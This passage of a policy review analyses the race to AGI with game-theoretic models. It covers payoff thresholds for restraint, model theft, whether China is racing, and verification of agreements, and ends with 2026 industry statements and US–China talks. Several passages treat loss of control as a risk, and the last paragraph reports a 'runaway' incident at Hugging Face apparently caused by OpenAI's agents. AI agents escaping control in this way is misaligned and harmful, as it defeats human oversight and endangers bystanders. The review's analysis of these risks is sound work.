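The game becomes a stag hunt only when the paper raises the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, so the conclusion depends more on the benefits of cooperation than on the dangers that take up much of the paper. The paper justifies the increase by arguing that cooperation would reduce those dangers without making war more likely, and could even build trust. These are good reasons, but they do not show how large the increase should be, and the paper does not assess how likely cooperation on the necessary scale is. If the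 value rose only to 3.5, restraint would be the better choice only if the rival was at least 67% likely to hold back.

The dangers could strengthen the case for restraint more if they also lowered the value of racing alone. A state without a competitor would be under less pressure, but it could still lose control of its system or provoke an attack. If racing alone were worth 2 instead of 3, restraint would be the better choice whenever the chance that the rival also showed restraint was above 50%, even without any added benefit from cooperation.

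Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that a state's choice affects its rival's, which the table does not capture. Suppose the rival has a 60% chance of holding back if the state does, but only a 10% chance if the state races. With the payoffs of the more dangerous race, restraint is then better, worth 1.8 on average against 1.3 for racing. Racing would still be better if the rival had already made its choice, whatever that choice was. This may be the paper's strongest reason not to race, but it requires a rival that can see restraint and is willing to return it.

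They do not say what a state should do if it is certain its rival will race regardless. They consider this case unrealistic and are unsure of the payoffs. If human extinction would be much worse than domination by a rival, a mutual race might be worse than holding back alone. In that case, a state should refuse to race even against a rival that would never stop.

### Whether there would be one winner

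Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that the winner could dominate everyone else, as both sides have mostly assumed so far, largely because nuclear weapons protect even a weak state. His example is North Korea, which has 2% of China's population and a tiny economy. He compares war between great powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. Nuclear weapons made it more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more may bid higher. AGI could make a state much richer and better armed without changing that.

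Fearon also thinks even a very intelligent system would lack information it needed. It could not predict an attack if a general chose the route by tossing a coin in private. It also could not turn a brilliant weapon design into an army by itself, because people would have to build factories and settle thousands of practical questions on which their interests conflict.

Fearon accepts that the first state to use AGI in battle might seize territory that its opponent valued less, or disable an opponent's command systems for a time. His argument is mainly about states with nuclear weapons, so it is less reassuring for states without them. The winner of the race might also dominate a nuclear power by subversion instead of invasion, a danger Fearon expects AGI to increase. Rendall and colleagues object to his general scepticism about superintelligence. He asks how anyone can usefully define something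 nobody can yet conceive of, and they reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable.

If Fearon is right, *Against racing to AGI* sets the payoff too low for a state that holds back alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether the winner could dominate, but they leave this payoff at 0 throughout. With the benefits of cooperation included, a state must then be more than 33% confident that its rival will also hold back for restraint to be the better choice. Raising the payoff to 0.5 would reduce that threshold to 20%, and raising it to 1 would make restraint at least as good as racing whatever the rival did.

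### How long a lead lasts

A lead may also be hard to keep. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think dominance might require being many generations of AI ahead, not just one. A rival could prevent this by stealing the leading model. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where the top level would stop a determined attack by a powerful state. Reaching the higher levels would probably take more than a few months. A follower can also use distillation, which means training its own model on the answers a leading model gives to ordinary customers, to learn from the leader's work without repeating all of it.

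Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't estimate how far followers trail the leader. An estimate in months wouldn't settle the matter, because the same delay matters more once AI speeds up research. But even if research went ten times as fast as today, a follower whose spy copied the leader's newest model once a month could keep the gap to about ten months of progress at today's pace.

Someone who steals a model still needs computers to run it. Brundage, writing in the same collection as Fearon, expects other states to stay close behind the United States unless something changes, with computing power as their main limit. A thief with a tenth of the leader's chips could run only about a tenth as many copies of the same system. Leaders may also use AI to improve their security. Theft and imitation therefore make a lasting lead less likely but do not rule it out.

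Easy theft weakens the case for racing because the leader gains less by winning and has less time to spend on precautions. A rival that takes no precautions may also obtain the technology. Kreps's case for moving quickly does not have this weakness because it does not depend on winning. She sees AGI as shared infrastructure that could help governments predict how rivals would interpret their actions.

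### Whether China is racing

The case for racing also depends on there being a rival that is racing or soon will be. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, the AI policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh examined the claim that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence and use it to gain lasting dominance. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, he found that neither public rhetoric nor the available evidence on investment supports that claim. In a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues, he concluded that the story was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

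Rendall and colleagues add that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have an interest in competitive policies. Some people who repeat the story probably believe it. The American government has not acted consistently on the story, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell China its powerful H200 chips under certain conditions. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum pointed out in 2025 that governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, that researchers still moved between countries, and that developers released many leading models for anyone to download. They would expect much less of this in a real race between states.

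Public evidence cannot rule out a secret Chinese programme, although one large enough to matter would be hard to hide. China's aims may also be changing. Rendall and colleagues cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. This fits CNAS's later finding that AGI is becoming a higher priority there. Ó hÉigeartaigh's work is therefore good evidence against treating a race with China as already certain, but weaker evidence about what China will do next.

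Companies can race even if governments do not. Brundage notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have said in their safety policies that they may relax safeguards if competitors do. He also reports that companies sometimes used to hold new models back for many months, but outside testers now often get only days or weeks with them. Better procedures may explain part of the change, but he thinks competition does too.

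The need to stay ahead of China does not justify this rush among American companies to beat one another. If the United States has a lead of several months, its government could require all of them to use part of it for testing, and none would fall behind the others. Aschenbrenner recommended using a lead this way. If the lead is too short for this, it is already doubtful that winning will provide the promised time for safety work.

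## What it would take for rivals to cooperate

A government can order its own companies to slow down together, but nobody can order rival states to do so. An agreement between them will hold only if each state expects to do better by keeping it than by breaking it.

### Retaliation over many rounds

In the prisoner's dilemma described at the start, a project that sabotages a cooperative rival gets 8 instead of 6, so restraint fails if the projects choose only once. If they choose again and again, each can threaten to answer a single act of sabotage with sabotage in every later round. A project that cheats then gets 8 once and 3 from then on, while one that keeps the peace gets 6 every time. If *w* is the weight that a project gives to the next round compared with the present one, restraint is worth 6/(1 − *w*) and cheating 8 + 3*w*/(1 − *w*). Restraint is at least as good when

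*w* ≥ (8 − 6)/(8 − 3) = 0.4.

Because a race ends, *w* has to include the chance that there will be a next round. If a project values next year's payoff at 90% of this year's and sees an 80% chance that the race will still be going, its *w* is 0.72, which is high enough for the threat to work. If that chance drops to 40%, *w* is 0.36, which is too low. The temptation to sabotage also grows near the finish. If sabotage at that stage would bring a payoff of 16 instead of 8, *w* would have to be at least 0.77.

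If both projects know which round will be the last, each will sabotage the other in it, because no punishment can follow. But if sabotage in the last round is certain, the threat of it cannot deter sabotage in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Rivals can avoid this problem if they don't know when the race will end and another round always remains likely enough. Sarah Kreps considers it dangerous for nobody to know how close anyone is to AGI, but this uncertainty may also help sustain an agreement.

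None of this applies to the stag hunt, where each side does best to hold back if the other does, even in the last round. Each side only has to think the other is more likely than not to hold back.

### Five things that make cooperation easier

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, identify five factors that help AI companies cooperate on safety. They assume that many companies would like to develop AI more carefully but fear losing ground if they do so alone. High Trust means each company expects the others to cooperate. Shared Upside means they all gain a lot if they all cooperate, and Shared Downside means they all lose a lot if nobody does. Low Exposure means a company loses little if it cooperates and others don't, and Low Advantage means a company gains little by exploiting others' cooperation.

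Trust changes what a project believes about its rival, while the other four factors change the payoffs. The table shows the effect of moving one payoff by half a point in the two games used above.

| Factor | Change in payoff | Weight needed on the next round (prisoner's dilemma) | Confidence needed in the rival (stag hunt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.40 | 50% |
| Shared Upside | Mutual restraint rises by 0.5 | 0.30 | 40% |
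| Low Advantage | One-sided sabotage falls by 0.5 | 0.33 | 40% |
| Low Exposure | The victim's payoff rises by 0.5 | 0.40 | 33% |
| Shared Downside | Mutual sabotage falls by 0.5 | 0.36 | 33% |

Protecting the victim doesn't help in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where the question is whether a rival gains by cheating, but it helps a good deal in the stag hunt, where the obstacle is fear. Shared Downside can have opposite effects. If mutual sabotage became worse than being the only victim, the stag hunt would disappear, because restraint would be best whatever the rival did. The prisoner's dilemma would become a game of Chicken.

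A company can sometimes supply these factors with little effort. OpenAI, where all three of the paper's authors worked, gives Risk Salon as an example of Shared Upside. At this series of events, staff from different companies who deal with fraud and risk talk openly about their work. Askell and colleagues also recommend correcting harmful misconceptions about AI development, which might include an exaggerated idea of the reward for being first. In many industries latecomers do better, because they can learn from the leader's research and see what customers and regulators want.

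According to the paper, the race may also have no finish. Companies may compete indefinitely to stay ahead of one another, which would preserve the threat of retaliation in later rounds. But the paper cites research in which such contests tend to end with one dominant firm, which would have little to fear from the others' retaliation.

### When a state would gain by pausing

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that whether a state would gain by breaking a ban on superintelligence depends on how bad a disaster would be, though critics of a ban often say that every state would gain. In the preprint's model, two states each choose once whether to pause or race. A state that wins after pausing causes no disaster, while one that wins after racing has a 15% chance of causing one. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − *W* and a disaster −*C*.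 *W* is the winner's advantage, which resembles enmity in *Racing to the Precipice*. In that paper, defeat by a bitter enemy is as bad as a disaster, but in this model a disaster can be many times worse than defeat.

Let *P* be a state's chance of winning if both make the same choice, and *s* the chance that a racing winner avoids disaster, or 0.85. Racing against a state that pauses multiplies the odds of winning by exp(*B*), where *B* is (1 − *s*)/σ and σ measures how much luck affects the result. If its rival pauses, a state does best to pause too when

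*C* ≥ *W*(1 − exp(−*B*))(1 − *P*)/(1 − *s*) − 1.

If its rival races, a state still does best to pause when

*C* ≥ *sW*(exp(*B*) − 1)(1 − *P*)/(1 − *s*) − 1.

The table applies these formulas to four cases.

| Case | Both race if *C* is | Either outcome is stable if *C* is | Both pause if *C* is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal states, *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| Same, but *W* = 0.7 | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | Above 5.9 |
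| Same as the first, but σ = 0.2 | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | Above 2.2 |
| Same as the first, but one state is 73% likely to win | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Above 4.3 |

In the middle range the states are in a stag hunt, and whether they pause depends on trust. A smaller prize or more luck makes a pause easier to reach. In the last row the threshold for a stable pause is higher because the laggard has more to gain by racing. If the leader is 95% likely to win and *C* is below about 3.9, the leader pauses and the laggard races alone, which raises the laggard's chance of winning from 5% to 18%. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion".

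This answers the claim that racing always serves a state's interest, but it is a weaker argument for a ban than Roussel and colleagues suggest. In their model, a state that pauses can still win the prize safely, so a mutual pause is worth 0.5 to each of two equal states. During a real moratorium, neither state would get superintelligence. If each state valued that at 0.25 and nothing else changed, *C* in the first case would have to be above 3.6 instead of 1.6. They also describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in the model one of the two states always builds it.

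The 15% risk is an assumption too. Roussel and colleagues support it with surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction, but those answers do not yield the 15% figure. They also acknowledge other simplifications, including a single choice, only two states and a loser that stops work.

Roussel and colleagues believe that governments increasingly see loss of control as a grave danger. They cite open letters, a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence before it is demonstrably safe, and the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023. They also cite President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Public concern has grown, but this does not show that any government considers a disaster as bad as the model requires.

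### When competing companies would slow down

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh ask the same question about two companies that care only about profit. Each can change its speed at any time, to anything from 0 to 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, which is below 1. There is no risk as long as the more advanced company stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, both companies face a constant or rising risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

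A company's profit grows at a rate α as its own technology improves and shrinks at a smaller rate β as its rival's does. Let λ be the rate at which disaster strikes while the companies race. (Where the risk rises over time, λ is the constant rate that would make racing equally valuable.) The result then depends on two thresholds:

- If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), no stable outcome of the kind they mainly study keeps both companies at the speed of safety research.
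- If λ is between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, racing and pacing are both stable.
- If λ is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is stable and racing regardless of circumstances is not.

The thresholds differ because a company that slows down alone gives up its own growth, while one that slows down with its rival also benefits from the rival's slower progress. With α at 2, β at 1 and *g* at 0.5, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. Faster safety research lowers both, to 0.1 and 0.2 when *g* is 0.9, because racing then gives less of an advantage over pacing.

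When pacing works, a company that is ahead may have to stop or slow down until the other catches up, and then they advance together. Between the two thresholds, the companies can also sustain pacing by threatening to race for ever if either breaks away. The threat is believable because racing is the best reply to a rival that races. Much of the difficulty is in getting started. In one of the paper's examples, pacing would benefit both companies, but a company with a slight lead that slows down while its rival keeps racing ends up with about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start.

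Secrecy weakens the threat, because a company can build a lead before its rival finds out. Suppose the disaster rate is constant, *g* is 0.5, and the companies discount future profits at a rate of 3, as in the paper's examples. By the paper's formula, pacing can survive a detection delay seven times as long when λ is 0.9 as when it is 0.6. Above the upper threshold, pacing can survive any delay.

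The model has no finishing line, so it avoids the problem of the last round. It also assumes that both companies know how far safety research has got, which people in the field dispute. Its most worrying implication is that if a technology is only moderately risky (λ is low), two companies will race even if a disaster would kill bystanders, because their profits do not include that loss. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the companies took such losses into account. Legal liability could make them do so, but only if they could pay for the harm.

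### Sharing the project or the prize

Rivals could also merge their projects, which would leave nobody to outrun or sabotage. Or they could keep their projects separate and cooperate just on safety research. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) argues that the benefits of such cooperation and its dangers to national security both depend on the kind of research. Both sides could use a method for confirming that a data centre is not training a forbidden model, and sharing it reveals little. But research that makes AI systems follow instructions more reliably may also make them better weapons.

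Dividing the prize would leave the projects separate but reduce the temptation to cheat. Suppose the two projects in the prisoner's dilemma agree that a project that comes out ahead by sabotage must pay its victim 1. The payoffs for one-sided sabotage become 7 and 3, and the weight needed on the next round falls from 0.4 to 0.25. If the payment is more than 2, sabotage is no longer worthwhile even in a single round. However, the project that owes the payment has already broken one promise, so somebody else would have to hold the money.

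The main objection to a merger is that it concentrates power. A single project with no competitor could exploit the public, and whoever seized control of it would face no rival of equal power. Supporters can reply that a race may also end with one winner, whose rivals would have no say in how it used the technology. A joint project could require every partner's consent before any major use of the technology, so that no partner could turn it against another. That would protect the partners, but not countries outside the project or citizens whose own government joined in misusing the technology. Separate projects that advance at an agreed pace would concentrate less power, but each could still abandon the agreement.

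### Catching a cheat

Parties to an agreement might cheat, which is another common objection, but inspectors do not have to catch them immediately or every time. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, if a project discovers sabotage only after three rounds, *w* has to be at least 0.74 instead of 0.4. If inspectors have a one-in-four chance of noticing continued sabotage in each round, *w* has to be at least 0.73. A patient project would meet either condition early in a long race. Near the finish, when one round of undetected sabotage might decide the race, inspections would have to be much better.

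False alarms can also end cooperation. If each round brings a 10% chance that a project mistakes an accident for sabotage, permanent retaliation will end the agreement after about ten rounds on average, even if nobody cheats. Retaliating for a limited time would let cooperation resume, but it would deter cheating less.

A state that limits its AI has to show its rival that its known systems keep to the limits and that it has no hidden ones. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) argues that both would be hard to verify. The technology for inspecting known systems is still immature, and developers will want to keep some details secret. To rule out hidden systems, a rival might have to track most of the state's computing power.

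Companies that are willing to let an evaluator in are easier to check. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could benefit from committing to reveal their progress before they release a model. An outside evaluator inside the company could report that progress to competitors without handing over the technology. This would shorten the period in which a company could build a lead unnoticed.

### Promises by the leader

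Even perfect inspection would not remove a state's fear of what a rival will do after winning. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not engage in "trampling", their term for using powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. They say this approach deserves comparison with alternatives such as MAIM, but don't claim it is the best way to avoid a preventive war.

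They identify two obstacles. AI might make the United States so powerful that penalties that matter to it now would become trivial. The country's intentions could also change, because other people may take office or current leaders may want more once they can have it.

Many gestures of goodwill would therefore prove little. Suppose an aggressive government expects to gain 100 by overpowering its rivals later. It would give up 5 now to look peaceful and avoid being attacked first, so the sacrifice does not distinguish it from a sincere government. Public promises work a little better, because a government that broke them would damage its reputation. But American voters might not punish a leader for deceiving an adversary, and a state that dominated the world would depend less on other countries' trust.

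Patell and Guest see more promise in having a state put up collateral that it recovers only if it doesn't attack a rival. For example, the United States could place many of its AI chips in a country over which it had little control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. This arrangement could last indefinitely, whereas if money were held in escrow until a set date, an aggressive government could wait until then to attack. But the chips would have to be worth more than the gains from an attack, and a sufficiently powerful United States might take them back by force.

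The United States could also try to build AI systems that would refuse to help trample other countries, a remedy similar to the one Delaney considered. No developer can yet make refusals fully reliable. The rule against such help would also have to carry over to every successor the systems helped design, and cover ordinary inventions that could become weapons. A method for making an AI system's principles permanent would itself be dangerous, since somebody could use it to make bad principles permanent.

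Several weaker measures are available sooner. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. The government could appoint officials with a record of restraint, open secret weapons programmes to more oversight and give Congress more control over the use of force. New laws would need careful wording. For example, a 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as an operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and a first strike by AI-designed weapons might not meet either condition. Oversight of new AI weapons could also alarm rivals by suggesting that such weapons were on the way.

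These measures may still be worthwhile because they do not have to reassure a rival completely. Suppose China sees a 50% chance that AI could give a state a decisive advantage, a 60% chance that the United States would get it first, and a 40% chance that the United States would then trample China. The overall danger is 12%. If American restraint halved the last figure, the danger would fall to 6%, and a Chinese government willing to attack at 10% would hold back. Patell and Guest also point out that a promise may have to last only until the other side catches up. These measures would not make an accident less likely, since a state could sincerely renounce conquest and still lose control of its AI.

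### Preparing for a race that goes on

The AGI Rideout strategy, which Frelinger and Mueller proposed in April 2026, requires no agreement. It aims to avoid a strategic disaster whatever course the race takes, rather than to win the race or slow it. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. The strategy draws on developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry, and it also aims to keep as many options as possible open for later leaders.

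Resilience raises what a victim of sabotage keeps and lowers what a saboteur gains, so it provides both Low Exposure and Low Advantage. If it raised the victim's payoff in the prisoner's dilemma from 2 to 4 and lowered the saboteur's from 8 to 5, restraint would be the better choice whatever the rival did. Smaller changes to both payoffs could turn the dilemma into a stag hunt. A state can start building resilience alone, and it loses little if its forecasts about AGI are wrong. RAND adds in a July 2026 paper that good risk management could become a competitive advantage as damaging AI incidents grow more common.

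However, the strategy does not make a racing laboratory more careful, and spare equipment would not protect a country from an AI system that had escaped everyone's control. A rival may also struggle to tell forces meant to counter its weapons from forces meant to attack it.

### What companies and governments tried in 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement urging the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of AI. Governments could start developing these tools before they agreed on when to use them to slow AI down.

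Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, followed on 12 September with the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of development, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Fudenberg and Koh report that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support.

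The commitment on evaluators is the most useful of these responses, because it could let each company see what the other is doing. But it does not slow either of them down, and a company can praise a slower pace without adopting one. Companies that do not take part could also overtake those that do. A formal agreement between competitors to hold back products might break competition law unless the government approved it. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who fear that government intervention would mainly protect the established companies and their profits. That concern is reasonable if the rules keep newcomers out, but a limit that applied only to the most advanced models would fall mainly on the established companies.

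The American and Chinese governments announced a dialogue of their own later in September, during President Xi's visit to the United States. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the dialogue would meet by November. The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements. They match closely, except that the White House refers to "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese State Council refers to AI. Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, so the term does not show that the two governments share a concern about systems far beyond human ability.

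In November, before Trump travelled to China for his third meeting with Xi that year, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks were meant to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and set up a direct channel for warnings of serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. He also said the two countries should have no illusions about their differences.

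Afterwards Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. On the same trip Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, supports the understanding on human control but told VOA that nobody has worked out concrete scenarios in which AI errors would start or prolong a war. Without such scenarios, it is hard to say which decisions a human must make.

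Some pressure to do more came from within the industry. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, who was one of the three people who had proposed MAIM and was by then Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that people might lose control of superintelligence. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, shared it and called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

The dialogue, as the two governments have described it, limits neither country's pace and provides for no inspections. It would therefore help little if the race is a prisoner's dilemma, but it could help in a stag hunt, where each side mainly needs to understand the other. The incident channel might be most valuable after an accident like the one at Hugging Face, when a quick warning could stop the victim from treating a runaway system as an attack. But a government can't warn of an incident it doesn't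 know about, and OpenAI took about a week to discover that its own agents were responsible. The channel would work much better if both countries also required their companies to report such incidents to the government at once.
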